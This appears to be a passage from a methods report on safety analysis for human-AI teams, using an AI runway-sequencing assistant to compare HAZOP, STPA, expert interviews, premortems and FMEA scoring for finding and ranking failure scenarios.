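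The low-fuel emergency, in which the pilot's radio call reaches the controller but not ISA, is a good test of both methods. Applying the guideword "part of" to the information ISA receives would reveal this scenario if someone at the table thought of fuel. In an STPA, the unsafe action would be leaving the aircraft in fourth place when it is low on fuel. The controller heard the call, so she had the information she needed. In such a case, Thomas tells analysts to look for another input that conflicts with the correct one. ISA's order is such an input, and an analyst who identifies it can easily go on to ask what she thinks ISA knows. STPA seems more dependable because it starts from the harm and works back to her belief.

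A small design team could reasonably use guidewords wherever information passes between the person and the AI, and keep STPA for the few commands that could cause a serious accident.

### When two safe actions are unsafe together

In ordinary STPA, an unsafe control action has one source, but a team can cause an accident through two actions that are each safe on their own. Suppose the approach controller asks BAW to keep its speed up and the tower controller clears KLM to take off. These actions are dangerous only in combination, because the first is safe if the runway is free and the second is safe if BAW is slowing down.

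Kopeikin's *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* extends STPA to such combinations. Its method, STPA-Teaming, identifies gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches of authority. At the tower, a gap could occur if the approach controller and the tower controller each expect the other to slow BAW down. An overlap could occur if both give BAW a speed. A transfer happens at a shift change, when the outgoing controller may leave before her replacement has understood the order. A mismatch occurs if the controller thinks a steady number on a strip is ISA's proposal while her colleague thinks it is the controller's own decision.

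Combinations are hard to analyze because there are so many. If three parties each have three possible actions, and each action may happen or not, there are 2⁹, or 512, combinations even without differences in timing. Kopeikin handles this with an algorithm that works at a more abstract level and automates part of the search. He also adds nine patterns of collaboration to the control structure, so the analyst has to consider them when looking for causes.

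Another extension, STPA-Coordination, examines nine elements of coordination, including authority, communication, predictability and common understanding. *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* (Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues, 2026) applied it to a five-day course for military drone operators in Norway. The operators controlled up to three drones and took turns as mission operator, who assigned tasks, and vehicle operator, who handled launch, landing and batteries.

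Operators sometimes could not tell whether a message from a colleague was an order or a suggestion, particularly when they were switching roles. When they worked with several drones, alerts such as "new detection" came so often that people missed signals or responded late. In a clear example of a mismatch, the drones' fallback procedures worked reliably when the radio link failed or batteries ran low, but operators were unsure which sensor had priority and whether a drone would continue its task.

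Stensrud and colleagues did not compare their structured approach with an informal analysis, so their study does not really support their claim that it gave a completeness informal methods could not achieve. They also chose the method after observers had recorded coordination problems on the course, so the analysis did not predict those problems. It was still useful, because it organised the problems and turned them into proposals for the interface and the training.

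### The what-ifs for ISA

Kirwan and colleagues used SHELL, a model Hawkins developed in 1982, to derive their published scenarios for ISA. SHELL's headings are software (here meaning procedures), hardware, environment and liveware (people), and the model also covers the interactions between them. The HAIKU team combined it with the operations sequence diagram and asked at least one what-if question under each heading.

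Under procedures, they asked what happens when ISA changes the order during normal operations. In one version the controller goes along with ISA, and in the other she disagrees and changes the order herself. They concluded that ISA has to adapt to what she does and that she has to keep track of what ISA is doing. The later prototype adapts to her actions when it registers her click on KLM.

The hardware question was what happens if the connection between ISA and the screen fails. Changes then no longer reach the strips, and the controller may not notice because an outdated order can look exactly like a current one that hasn't changed. Kirwan and colleagues concluded that the designers needed to make data transmission reliable and let the controller see the state of the system and its connection at all times. They also warned controllers against relying too heavily on ISA.

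For the environment, the team imagined a flying school starting operations without notice. Its aircraft appear on radar, but they have no electronic strips and ISA doesn't include them in the order. The controller has to make each strip by hand and fit it into the sequence. The team therefore asked for a function that sorts all strips automatically, including those the controller has added. Until she has made the strips, ISA still leaves these aircraft out of the sequence.

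The question about people was what happens if the order changes during a shift handover. The incoming controller has to form a picture of the traffic immediately, while it is changing. Kirwan and colleagues proposed adding a short briefing about ISA to the handover checklist and, more generally, a display that someone who has just sat down can understand at once.

All four scenarios are sensible and led to something a designer could act on. The headings ensured some variety, which is their main advantage over a free discussion. But none of the scenarios centres on ISA recommending a bad order while the connection is working, which is perhaps the first thing an outsider would ask about an AI. SHELL has no separate heading for a machine that gives advice, so a team has to remember to ask about this case.

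Stroeve and colleagues later covered this case. They used brainstorming, the HAZOP and the simulator trials to gather a longer list of conditions that might vary. The list includes blocked radio channels, slow reactions, a sudden breakdown of ISA, and errors in the arrival estimate when conditions differ from the training data. Pilots might also misunderstand a change in the order and enter the runway without clearance.

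They then combined some of these conditions. In one scenario, an arriving aircraft is first in the order and a departing one is waiting. ISA calculates that there is time for the departure and moves it to first place, while something near the runway distracts the controller. When she looks back, she is briefly confused, then clears the departure because the strips show it as next. By then the arriving aircraft is too close and has to go around. Even if ISA's estimate was right, the delay alone could have used up the gap, and a wrong estimate would make the situation worse. A guideword table that takes one deviation at a time would list the distraction and the bad estimate in separate rows, and neither might look very alarming.

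In the other scenario, ISA indicates that there is no longer time for a departure, but the controller disagrees and clears it anyway. The arriving aircraft may have to go around if ISA is right, but the controller has correctly saved time if ISA is wrong. The analyst therefore has to decide who is right before answering "What if the controller rejects the order?" A team that runs only one version will conclude that controllers should trust ISA more or less, depending on which version it ran.

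### Comparing methods on the same system

Most claims that one method finds more than another come from the people who developed it. Thomas reports that in every application, his formal process found important scenarios or causes that people had previously overlooked. He lists 14 applications, in fields such as nuclear power, aviation and cars. Ten of these are MIT theses or name Thomas, who is at MIT, as an author. Any second look at a system is also likely to find something new, whatever method the analyst uses. Thomas acknowledges that his process has more rules and takes longer to teach, and says it's unclear whether it takes longer to carry out.

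Kopeikin's case study has a firmer baseline, an earlier hazard analysis of the same system. He applied STPA-Teaming to crewed aircraft working with uncrewed ones and found causes that the earlier analysis had not. Here too, the developer evaluated his own method, and Leveson supervised the thesis. The extra causes are useful, but a fair comparison would also count the causes that the earlier analysis found and STPA-Teaming missed.

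In the mammography study, Stefanakos and colleagues applied a method from each family to one workflow. They worked with radiographers, roboticists and people with experience of limited mobility to describe the procedure in eight steps. They first applied SHARD to every action and decision. Deviations in timing stood out where the radiographer, patient and robot had to coordinate closely, and wrong values often came from configuration or calibration. They then used STPA to look for unsafe actions by the radiographer, such as triggering the X-ray before checking that the patient's posture was stable, and by the patient, such as moving before the robot had returned to a safe position.

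After the SHARD analysis, the team revised an early requirement that the robot respond to the radiographer's commands in less than a second. They added that the robot may act only when the system is initialised, the patient is ready and the posture is valid, and that the one-second limit applies from then on. Under the original requirement, the robot had to respond quickly even when doing so could hurt someone. The team also derived new requirements from the two analyses together, including a period of stillness after every change of posture.

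The study can't show which method is better, and Stefanakos and colleagues didn't design it to. They limited STPA to human actions and deliberately left out the technical faults that SHARD had already found. They concluded that many hazards came from timing and misunderstanding rather than broken parts. This is plausible, but their methods made that result more likely. Two of SHARD's five guidewords are about timing, and an STPA limited to user errors was unlikely to identify broken sensors.

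In a better comparison, the organisers would give the same description to several teams of similar experience, assign each team a method and keep the teams apart. For each method, they would then count the valid scenarios that no other method produced, the invalid scenarios and the hours spent. This would not test whether a longer list predicts more of the failures that later occur.

Computers can already do some of the clerical work. Thomas notes that his fixed wording makes it possible to automate parts of the scenario step, and Kopeikin's algorithm does something similar for combinations. A language model could also suggest the causes that fill each template. Designers would have to compare its suggestions with a list made independently by experts to find omissions, and check each suggestion against the actual design. For example, a model might wrongly assume that ISA listens to the radio.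 That error would be easy to miss in a long, fluent list, and it would remove the low-fuel mismatch from the analysis.

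## Drawing what-if scenarios out of domain experts

ISA's developer would spot the mistake about the radio at once, and a tower controller could explain why it matters, since pilots usually report a problem by voice. Guidewords and STPA both start from a written description, so they tend to miss anything its writer didn't know. Domain experts can fill those gaps, but they rarely produce a finished scenario when asked what could go wrong. They mention a worry about busy periods or tell a story about last week, and the interviewer has to help them turn it into a sequence of events.

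### Whom to invite

In Kirwan and colleagues' review team at HAIKU, a human factors practitioner leads the designer, one or more operational users and one or more of the AI's developers. Suppose the team asks what happens when a crew is slow to take off. The controller knows how often crews are slow, the developer knows whether ISA's estimate allows for it, and the designer knows whether the strip has room for a warning. Without the developer, the others might spend an hour on a fault that the software cannot have.

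The team answers 160 questions about the planned system, deciding for each whether the design meets the requirement, the requirement is irrelevant, or it is too early to judge. Some of the published answers for ISA show how easily a review team can reassure itself. The team wrote that ISA's alert was "pretty clear", but noted under another question that some participants in the first trial had missed the arrows. It also set aside a question about fatigue because ISA required no sustained performance, though a controller who would sit beside ISA for a whole shift might disagree. Kirwan and colleagues want users who have already tried the system in a simulation or mock-up. This helps because those users can report what happened to them as well as what they think of the design.

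An analysis of one to five days with four people attending throughout takes 4 to 20 person-days, not counting preparation. For a small tower, releasing a controller from the roster may be harder than paying for the time.

A single controller also brings only her own habits and memories. McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues (2018) wrote the *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* at MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government. They recommend interviewing three to five experts in every role as a bare minimum. For ISA, this would mean at least nine interviews, with three tower controllers, three approach controllers and three pilots. The experts should have done the job recently or trained others to do it.

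Dominguez, McDermott and Brown (2020), in *Human Machine Teaming Elements of AI-enabled Course of Action Wargaming*, describe a smaller effort for an AI that would help US Army staffs compare battle plans. They interviewed six instructors from Army leadership schools, two at a time, in three two-hour sessions with one interviewer and two note-takers. Pairing the experts kept the sessions to six hours, whereas six separate 90-minute interviews would have taken nine. However, the second expert in each pair heard the first one's answer. Instructors may also describe the work as they teach it, so it would help to include a few people who currently do it.

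Some failures depend on rules rather than on skill or software. *Violet Teaming in Practice* describes a workshop whose organisers formed groups of four or five and tried to give each group a technical expert, a security expert, a policy expert and someone from the field of application. In one group, the policy experts pointed out that a promising proposal needed legal powers that the agency in the scenario lacked. At an airport, the person who writes the local procedures could spot similar problems.

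### Retelling a real incident

The Critical Decision Method is an interview about one difficult event that the expert lived through. The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed it in the 1980s from an older technique for collecting critical incidents. Interviewers have since used it with fire commanders, tank platoon leaders and paramedics. The expert goes over the event several times, answering more detailed questions on each pass. A common version has four passes, shown here with invented questions for a tower controller.

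| Pass | Purpose | Sample question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Choose an incident and hear it from start to finish | Can you tell me about a time when your landing order fell apart and you had to rebuild it? |
| 2 | Build a timeline and find the decisions | When did you first know that the second aircraft was too fast, and what were you doing then? |
| 3 | Find out what lay behind each decision | What told you that the gap was closing? What did you expect to happen next? |
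| 4 | Change something and ask "what if" | What if the strips had shown a different order at that moment? What if a trainee had been in your seat? |

The timeline should include the person's thoughts and perceptions, which designers often don't know, as well as visible events. In *Critical Incident Technique*, a set of steps from the US health research agency AHRQ, the analyst records both, along with the time and duration of each event.

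Suppose a controller recalls holding a departure even though the gap looked long enough. On the third pass, she explains that the pilot read back his clearance hesitantly, so she expected him to be slow. On the fourth, the interviewer asks what would have happened if ISA had put that aircraft into the gap. The nominal scenario assumes that ISA's estimate of the take-off time is right for the crew, but it would be wrong for this one because ISA has no access to the pilot's voice. Her account also gives the designers reason to expect that an experienced controller will sometimes reject a good-looking order without being able to point to anything on the screen.

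It makes sense to ask about incidents that ended well. A go-around leaves a report, but a conflict that the controller prevented ten seconds earlier usually doesn't, and that conflict may reveal more about what she would need from ISA.

The method has two drawbacks for this purpose. A full review of one incident can take an hour, according to McDermott and colleagues. Also, every incident comes from a tower without ISA, so the controller considers the AI only on the last pass, when she has to guess what would have happened. Her answer is a prediction of her own behavior, and people don't always do what they predict, so it is weaker evidence about the work than her account of the real event.

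### Interviewing people about a partner they have not met

McDermott and colleagues designed their interview for systems that are still on paper. It lasts about 90 minutes. In the first half hour, the interviewer describes the planned system, asks the expert to write down three to five main tasks on a large sheet of paper and to say which are mentally hardest, and then asks how existing automation helps or fails to help. A shortened version of the Critical Decision Method follows, meant to collect quick examples without a full reconstruction. The remaining hour is for questions about working with the new system. Adapted to the tower, some of them would be:

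- In what conditions do the radar or the strips usually mislead you?
- When did you last feel confused about what a system was doing?
- Have you ever missed something important because it didn't stand out?
- If a new colleague took over your position, what would worry you most?
- What would tell you that ISA's assumptions no longer fitted the traffic?

The question about the new colleague is particularly good for finding failures. A controller may struggle to say what she knows, but she can easily list what newcomers get wrong, such as forgetting that the sea breeze arrives at about noon. A designer can then check each mistake against the data ISA receives.

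Experts often answer in general terms because they don't want to bore the interviewer. McDermott and colleagues suggest asking for an example or for "a time when" something happened, and they warn against accepting textbook answers. They also recommend sending each expert the notes to correct. They prefer a good note-taker to an audio recording because transcription takes a long time, although automatic transcription has weakened this argument since 2018.

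They want to write requirements, so they sort the answers under ten themes, including observability and calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches the system's actual reliability. An analyst who wants scenarios has to use the same answers differently. For example, if a controller says she would want to know how old ISA's data are, the requirement is to display their age, while the what-if scenario is that the data stop updating and the strips keep showing the old numbers.

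The guide includes advice to reassure experts that the system will not replace them. An interviewer should do so only if it's true, since a controller who doubts it may also doubt the rest of the conversation. The guide's sample description of a planned system, an Army planning tool, lists what the software can do and almost nothing that it can't. That may be enough for collecting experts' wishes, but someone looking for failures should add the limits, for instance that ISA doesn't receive radio calls and leaves out aircraft that have no strip.

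### Writing an incident that has not happened

A future incident, like the one that Dekker and Woods wrote, gives experts a specific event in the planned system and asks them to deal with it. This technique reaches situations that nobody can remember, which matters because of the envisioned-world problem. For ISA, an invented incident might read as follows:

> ISA has worked reliably for three years. The controller on duty qualified after it was introduced and has never built a landing order in busy traffic without it. At 11:40, with three aircraft approaching and two waiting to depart, the sequence numbers vanish from all the strips.

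No such controller exists today, so there is no one to interview using the Critical Decision Method. A group of current controllers can still work out what she would need. The facilitator might ask what she should do first, where she would find the information, whom she would call, and what the approach controller would assume she was doing. The questions should follow the order of events, and the group should commit to each answer before hearing what happens next.

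Disagreement among the experts is useful, as it was for Dekker and Woods. If one controller would stop all departures and another would let the first one go, the designers learn that the fallback procedure is unclear, even if they can't tell which controller is right.

The writer of a future incident strongly influences its outcome. ISA will look dangerous if it fails at the worst possible moment and harmless if traffic is light. A controller who is not taking part in the session should therefore read the incident beforehand and remove anything implausible. The facilitator also needs supporting material, such as a picture of the screen and a page of the future procedures, or participants will fill in missing details from the tower they know.

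### Assuming the failure and asking for the cause

In a premortem, a group starts from a bad result and works out what could have led to it. Klein (2007) describes the procedure in *Performing a Project Premortem*. After the team has heard the plan, the leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down every reason they can think of, including reasons that would normally seem impolite. Each person then reads out one new reason in turn, starting with the project manager, until no reasons are left. Afterwards the manager uses the list to improve the plan.

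Klein's best example concerns software for military planners. One team member had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting. In the premortem, he pointed out that an algorithm would take hours to run on some of the laptops used in the field, where people needed quick results. The developers had already built a faster version but had been reluctant to mention it, so the team had all the information it needed before the session started.

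Klein intended the method for projects, which affects the answers. In one session, an executive blamed the imagined failure of an environmental project on a loss of interest after the chief executive retired. That may be a real risk, but it isn't a what-if scenario for a tower. If a facilitator says "ISA has failed", people may well talk about budgets and training schedules. It would be better to announce a specific operational result, such as "It is next June. BAW has just gone around because KLM was still on the runway, and ISA was working. What happened?" Even then, people usually answer with causes such as "she didn't trust it". The group still has to turn each cause into a sequence, with a first event and an explanation of why nobody stopped what followed.

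### The evidence for premortems

Klein supports the premortem with a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. Collins explains in *The premortem* that people who imagined an event as certain and already past produced about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might occur. The researchers counted the reasons but did not assess their quality. A controller who lists thirteen causes instead of ten may not have added any useful ones. Klein writes that people who picture an event as having already happened become 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it, which is not quite what the paper found, though the figure often appears in descriptions of the premortem.

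As Collins describes it, the comparison also cannot show whether people produce more reasons because they regard the event as certain or because they look back on it from a later time, since both changed together. A cleaner test would include people who are told that ISA will certainly cause a go-around next June, which keeps the certainty but leaves the event in the future. A facilitator can use both without extra effort by saying that the failure has already happened.

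Veinott and colleagues tested the whole technique in 2010. Collins reports that they had 178 university students evaluate a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak under one of five conditions. The premortem lowered confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing its pros and cons or listing only its cons. The researchers attributed this to students assuming that failure was certain and concentrating on the reasons for it. When the students then thought of solutions, their confidence rose most in the premortem condition. Lower confidence is useful if the plan is bad, but the result doesn't show whether the students found the plan's real weaknesses.

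The most relevant experiment is Gallop and colleagues' from 2016, because they did assess quality. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six and trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem. Every team had 45 minutes to identify risks in the same plan for adding a proximity fuse to a torpedo and to recommend changes. A panel of senior academics, who did not know which technique each team had used, scored each risk for creativity and plausibility. Risks that scored above 70 on both counted as "quality" risks. Collins reports that the premortem teams found significantly more of these and proposed more effective changes. They were also better at finding the rare, severe risks that people had missed in the historical case behind the exercise.

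This result is encouraging, especially because the participants were experienced. But they worked in teams, so the experiment compared only about 17 to 25 groups, all working on the same plan. Gallop and colleagues compared the premortem with brainstorming, so their result doesn't show that a premortem would find more than a HAZOP or a good incident interview.

Field reports are also positive, but harder to interpret. EFCOG, an association of contractors that run US Department of Energy sites, reviewed 39 premortems held over almost eight years at the Savannah River Site, a nuclear facility in South Carolina. The reviewers concluded that premortems had made project teams much better at identifying risks, but they were assessing a practice that the site already favoured. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, followed ten teams with 68 members through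 a year-long project. The teams named an average of 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 remedies, but they did not always act on what they had named. One common reason was that their games were too complex, yet surprisingly few teams simplified their designs.

A premortem can also lead people to blame the wrong causes. Gandhi (2021), in *Problems with Premortems*, found that the exercise reduced overconfidence but led people to blame imagined failures on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, rather than their own skill or effort. In a session on ISA, the controllers might blame the software and the developers might blame the controllers. Including both groups should help, and the facilitator can ask everyone to name at least one cause in their own work.

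A design team with one afternoon and one controller would probably learn most from an incident interview, since a premortem doesn't work well with only one person. With six people and a mock-up, the team could start with a 45-minute premortem and then work through the most worrying cause of failure as a future incident.

### How sessions go wrong

Recent and dramatic events come to mind easily, so they seem likelier than they are and crowd out other scenarios. If a drone closed the runway in August, experts in a September session will suggest many scenarios involving drones. People also tend to forget what is missing from a list in front of them. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing Overconfidence* describes an experiment in which hospitality managers saw part of a fault tree, a diagram that branches from a failure to its possible causes, with six of the twelve causes removed. If they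 had been properly aware of the missing causes, they would have moved the probability of those causes into the category "all other", but they moved very little of it.

Experts should therefore write their own lists before they see anyone else's, including the analysts' guideword table. The facilitator can then show them the nominal scenario and ask for at least one event at each step, which forces them to think about things other than the drone. It also takes little extra effort to ask for an incident from another season or from more than two years ago.

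People also keep quiet in front of those who outrank them. McDermott (2023) describes a class in which Klein let the participants study the agenda and then asked for questions or comments, but nobody spoke. McDermott had noticed oddities in the order of events but explained them away. The silence turned out to be part of the lesson. If a room of professionals will not question an agenda in front of a respected teacher, a junior controller is unlikely to contradict the head of the tower about safety.

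The usual remedy is to have each person list their worries silently first, because a worry is harder to drop once it is written down. Klein has the project manager read first, which may show the others that admitting a weakness is acceptable, but may also tell them which weaknesses the manager considers important. In a tower with a strong hierarchy, the most junior person could start instead, or the facilitator could collect the lists and read them out without names. McDermott and colleagues avoid the problem by interviewing experts separately, but then one expert's remark can't remind another of something.

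Experts also tend to jump to solutions, because solving problems is their job. A controller who hears that the connection to the screen has failed may answer, "I'd just send the second one around." The scenario then ends before anyone has asked how she would notice the failure. The facilitator can write the solution on a separate sheet, promise to return to it, and ask what she would have seen and done in the seconds before. The organisers of the violet-teaming workshop showed participants the whole programme at the start, so everyone knew a session on remedies would follow the session on misuse. *Violet Teaming in Practice* reports that this made people more willing to discuss weaknesses openly. The results from Veinott's students are another reason to keep solutions for later, since thinking of solutions restored their confidence, whether or not the solutions would have worked.

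Finally, people imagine the tools they already have. A controller asked how ISA might fail may describe the failures of her present strips. Experts may also describe a perfect assistant that nobody plans to build, for example when answering one of MITRE's questions, about what they would want a robot like C-3PO from *Star Wars* to do. A mock-up that the expert can use for half an hour deals with both problems better than any description. If there is no mock-up, the interviewer can describe one specific exchange with ISA, including something it gets wrong, and ask the expert to explain it back before the questions begin.

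It is harder to decide how much of the scenario to fix in advance. The violet-teaming organisers gave each group a role, a goal, resources and constraints, which led to a shared understanding of the task and fewer unproductive debates. They left some details open in the misuse session, where groups played attackers deciding whether a planned AI for detecting disease outbreaks would help them. Some groups lost time arguing about what to focus on, but the organisers say these open discussions also produced the most valuable and novel insights. The groups concluded that the AI would be of little use for designing a harmful agent, but that an attacker might use it to create false alarms that hid a real attack.

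Although there was no comparison group, these impressions suggest that a facilitator could reasonably start with an open-ended question, let the experts digress for a fixed time, and then specify the assumptions behind each idea worth pursuing.

### From a worry to a testable scenario

The following conversation is invented, as are its numbers. An interviewer, a tower controller and one of ISA's developers are looking at a mock-up.

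The controller says she doesn't like the idea of ISA when it's busy. The interviewer asks when she was last busy enough to worry about it, rather than why she dislikes it. "Saturday," she says. "Approach rang me about a diversion just as I had one landing and one lined up behind him." He asks how long the call lasted. "Twenty seconds. Long enough." He asks where she was looking. "At my notepad. I was writing down a callsign."

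The interviewer asks her to put Saturday's traffic on the mock-up. RYR is landing, KLM has entered the runway behind it, ready to go once RYR is clear, and BAW is third. "Now the phone rings," he says, "and three seconds later BAW speeds up. ISA moves BAW to second place. The strip blinks for ten seconds and stops. What do you see when you hang up?"

"BAW second," she says, then frowns. "But he can't be second. I've got KLM sitting on the runway." She thinks she would clear KLM to take off at once if there were still room, and otherwise send BAW around. She adds that she might lose a few seconds wondering whether ISA had information she didn't. The interviewer writes down both responses without discussing which is better. He asks the developer whether ISA registers that an aircraft has lined up. The developer isn't sure, because he had assumed that KLM would still be waiting beside the runway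 when the order changed.

The nominal scenario contains the same assumption, at the step where the controller tells KLM to wait. Her worry about busy periods has become an event that contradicts it, and the interviewer can write it down in a form that somebody could test:

- **Starting conditions:** daylight, one experienced controller, RYR landing, KLM lined up on the runway and BAW approaching.
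- **Events:** the controller takes a 20-second phone call. Three seconds into the call, BAW speeds up and ISA moves it to second place.
- **Expected response:** after the call, she notices the conflict and either clears KLM to take off or sends BAW around.
- **Failure:** she has done neither by the time BAW is two nautical miles from the runway, or she clears BAW to land while KLM is still on it.

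The controller reads it through and changes one thing. On a Saturday, she says, the phone would ring twice.

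## Choosing which scenarios to pursue and recording them

A second phone call adds one more scenario, and the list grows quickly as designers add steps and combine deviations. If the designers add three steps for the approach controller to the nine in the ISA sequence, twelve steps and seven guidewords give 84 single deviations. These form 84 × 83 ÷ 2, or 3,486, pairs. The team can drop some of the 252 pairs on the same step, since a message can't be both missing and late. Even without all 252, the remaining 3,234 pairs would take about 540 hours at ten minutes each.

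Discussion also takes less effort than simulation. Stroeve and colleagues estimated one day for ISA's HAZOP and 90 days with eight people for its simulator study. The designers therefore have to choose which scenarios to pursue, and someone else should be able to see why they chose them.

### Reasons for choosing a scenario

Analysts usually consider severity first, because a collision cannot be undone. Almost any event near a runway can end in a collision if the analyst assumes enough bad luck, so it is fairer to rate each scenario by the worst result it could lead to without a further failure.

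Choosing scenarios by likelihood favours the events that controllers will meet every week. Even a mild event can affect how much they trust ISA, and the HAIKU group spent most of its HAZOP on ordinary reordering because it would happen most often. But there is no failure data for a new AI yet, so a likelihood rating is mostly a guess.

A scenario also deserves attention if the event is hard to notice. A controller notices a blank screen at once, but may not notice an outdated order on the strips because it looks normal.

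The team should then ask who would stop the event from doing harm. In one HAZOP case, ISA failed to detect BAW's extra speed. According to Stroeve and colleagues, the group listed two existing safeguards, both of which depend on people. The controller could notice the speed, or BAW's crew could notice it during landing checks. The group still saw no safety consequence, reasoning that the controller would reorder the traffic herself, perhaps a little late if she relied on ISA. The group considered a false alarm more serious. That ranking is open to doubt, because a controller who relies on ISA is also less likely to be watching BAW's speed.

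Finally, two events may have a shared cause. As an invented example, suppose that a wrong arrival estimate and a distracting phone call each occur in one shift out of 100. If they are independent, they coincide in one shift out of 10,000. Now suppose that both occur only in storms, which affect one shift in 50, and that each has an even chance of happening in a storm. Each still occurs in one shift out of 100, but they coincide in one out of 200, which is 50 times as often as if they were independent. A team should therefore look for pairs with a common cause before it considers random pairs.

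Here is how the reasons might apply to four ISA scenarios, with invented ratings:

| Scenario | Worst result without a further failure | How often | What the controller notices | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The connection to the strips drops | BAW has to go around | Rarely | Nothing on the strips | Pursue |
| ISA misjudges BAW's arrival in a storm | BAW has to go around | A few days a year | Nothing until BAW is close | Pursue, together with a phone call |
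| The order changes several times a minute | She stops reading the numbers | Weekly | The changes themselves | Try it on a mock-up |
| The reason for a change is missing | She spends a few seconds working it out | Monthly | The missing text | Record it and leave it |

### Why scores are a poor substitute

Many industries combine such ratings into a single number. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team lists the ways each step can fail and scores each failure, usually from 1 to 10, for severity, probability and difficulty of detection. The team multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number and deals with the failures with the highest numbers first.

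*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) compares the results of two teams in English hospitals that separately analysed the use of the same two antibiotics. The teams described the same main steps. Each listed 50 failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists, and the teams' scores differed so much that they would have prioritised different problems.

Shebl and colleagues explain that multiplying the scores is also flawed because they are ranks, so an 8 is worse than a 4 but not twice as bad. A failure with severity 3, probability 8 and detection 8 gets 192, and so does one with severity 8, probability 3 and detection 8. If the team raises both severities by one point, the first failure rises to 256 but the second only to 216. The less severe failure then ranks higher, even though both severities rose by the same amount.

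Individual raters also disagree. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, which covers lung radiotherapy at a UK centre, staff members independently scored 34 failures. For half of the failures, their ratings differed by more than five points on at least one scale. Averaging the scores hides this disagreement. In *Real-time gated proton therapy*, individual risk numbers in one group of raters reached 320, but the highest average was 207.

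In *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA* (Rangel, Studinski and colleagues, 2026), nine physicists from different Canadian cancer centres scored the same 63 failures. They agreed more easily on severity and occurrence than on detectability, even after discussion. This is a problem for human-AI teams, which depend heavily on someone noticing failures. But the scores moved closer together after the group rewrote vaguely described failures as concrete examples. Designers should therefore write at least a rough scenario for each failure before rating it.

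The physicists also compared two ways of selecting failures. The traditional rule takes the top quarter of risk numbers plus anything with a severity of 8 or more. The newer one, from the car industry, uses a look-up table that gives severity the most weight and detectability the least. The number of failures selected depended on how the group combined its scores:

| Scores used | Traditional rule | Look-up table |
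|---|---|---|
| Average of all raters | 24 | 8 |
| Highest score from any rater | 30 | 38 |
| Highest severity, lowest occurrence, average detectability | 30 | 7 |

Rangel and colleagues conclude that the look-up table seems less affected by differences in scoring. This is hard to accept because, by their own counts, the table selected anywhere from 7 to 38 failures. With the combination they preferred, the shorter list also left out a collision with a patient, which had a severity of 9. They give detection little weight, reasoning that preventing an error usually works better than catching it. That is sensible for a treatment plan, but for ISA it would rank failures that look normal on the screen lower.

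Scores can still start a useful conversation. If one controller gives a lost connection a detection score of 2 and another gives it a 9, the facilitator should ask what each expects to see.

### How critical scenarios were chosen for ISA

Stroeve and colleagues don't reduce a scenario to a single number. In their seven-step cycle, a team:

1. sets objectives, scope and criteria
2. describes the people, systems and procedures
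3. lists conditions that may vary
4. builds critical scenarios
5. assesses them
6. combines the results
7. improves the assessment if the results are too uncertain.

The team does most of the selection at the fourth step. It starts from a bad result in one of ten performance areas, such as safety, efficiency or liability. For safety, this might be two aircraft coming too close together. The team then works out how each person and system could contribute to that result, and attaches the varying conditions that would make each contribution more likely. It groups similar conditions, and one group can serve several scenarios.

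This largely avoids having to consider thousands of pairs, because conditions are combined only if they lead to the same bad result. The eight example conditions that Stroeve and colleagues give for ISA would make 28 pairs. They worked out two scenarios, one with a distracted controller and one with a controller who disagrees with ISA. They chose these as illustrations and give no rule for how many scenarios to build or which to leave out, so analysts still have to use their judgement.

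The team can examine one scenario from several angles. Stroeve and colleagues suggest examining bad advice from ISA in terms of human factors, safety, responsibility and liability. For the final prototype, they judged safety and human factors acceptable or at least tolerable, but thought liability might be unacceptable because a controller could be held liable after following bad advice. They advised the designers, among other things, to show how certain ISA is, make changes of order more prominent, and train the arrival-time model on real traffic. The designers accepted all of their advice.

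The cycle also left important work undone. The simulator trials had not tested whether controllers detect a wrong order, and Stroeve and colleagues recommend deliberately inserting some. An earlier safety check, in which one expert answered 108 questions in under two hours, had found that the designers had not yet dealt with declared fuel emergencies, but neither of the two worked-out scenarios includes one. Stroeve and colleagues did not compare their cycle with other approaches, so it's unclear whether another method would have given the fuel emergency more priority.

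### A record that someone can test

The HAZOP form that Stroeve and colleagues describe has columns for the step, deviation, cause, consequence, indication, system defence and recommendations. These are enough for a discussion, but a test also needs a time limit and a pass criterion. Having only one column for indications also makes it easy to miss that the controller and ISA have different information.

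The record below covers the lost connection, one of the what-if scenarios that Kirwan and colleagues published for ISA. The details and times are invented and follow the nominal scenario.

| Field | Entry for the lost connection |
|---|---|
| Starting state | Daylight, one experienced controller. RYR is landing, KLM is waiting beside the runway and BAW is third. |
| Event | BAW speeds up. ISA moves it to second place, but the connection to the strips has just dropped. |
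| Cues for the controller | The strips still show KLM second, with no blinking. Radar shows BAW's speed. |
| Cues for ISA | It has BAW's track and the new order. The developer must confirm whether it can tell that the strips did not update. |
| Cues for the crews | KLM's crew expects to leave after RYR. BAW's crew knows its own speed but not the planned order. |
| Expected response | The controller keeps KLM off the runway, stops using ISA's order and tells the approach controller. |
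| Time limit | Until RYR leaves the runway, about 50 seconds after the connection drops. |
| Consequence | She clears KLM into a gap that is too short, and BAW has to go around. |
| Assumption tested | The connection works, or the controller will notice that it doesn't. |
| Pass criterion | She does not clear KLM, and before the time limit she says that the strips are out of date. |

The pass criterion has two parts because the controller might hold KLM for another reason, such as a slow crew. BAW would then land safely, but she would still trust the strips. The 50-second limit is only the time available, and whether she can do everything in that time is a separate calculation.

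The designers should also record the version of ISA, why they chose the scenario and each person's ratings. For a rejected scenario, they need to write only one line giving the reason, so that someone can reconsider the scenario if the reason stops being true.

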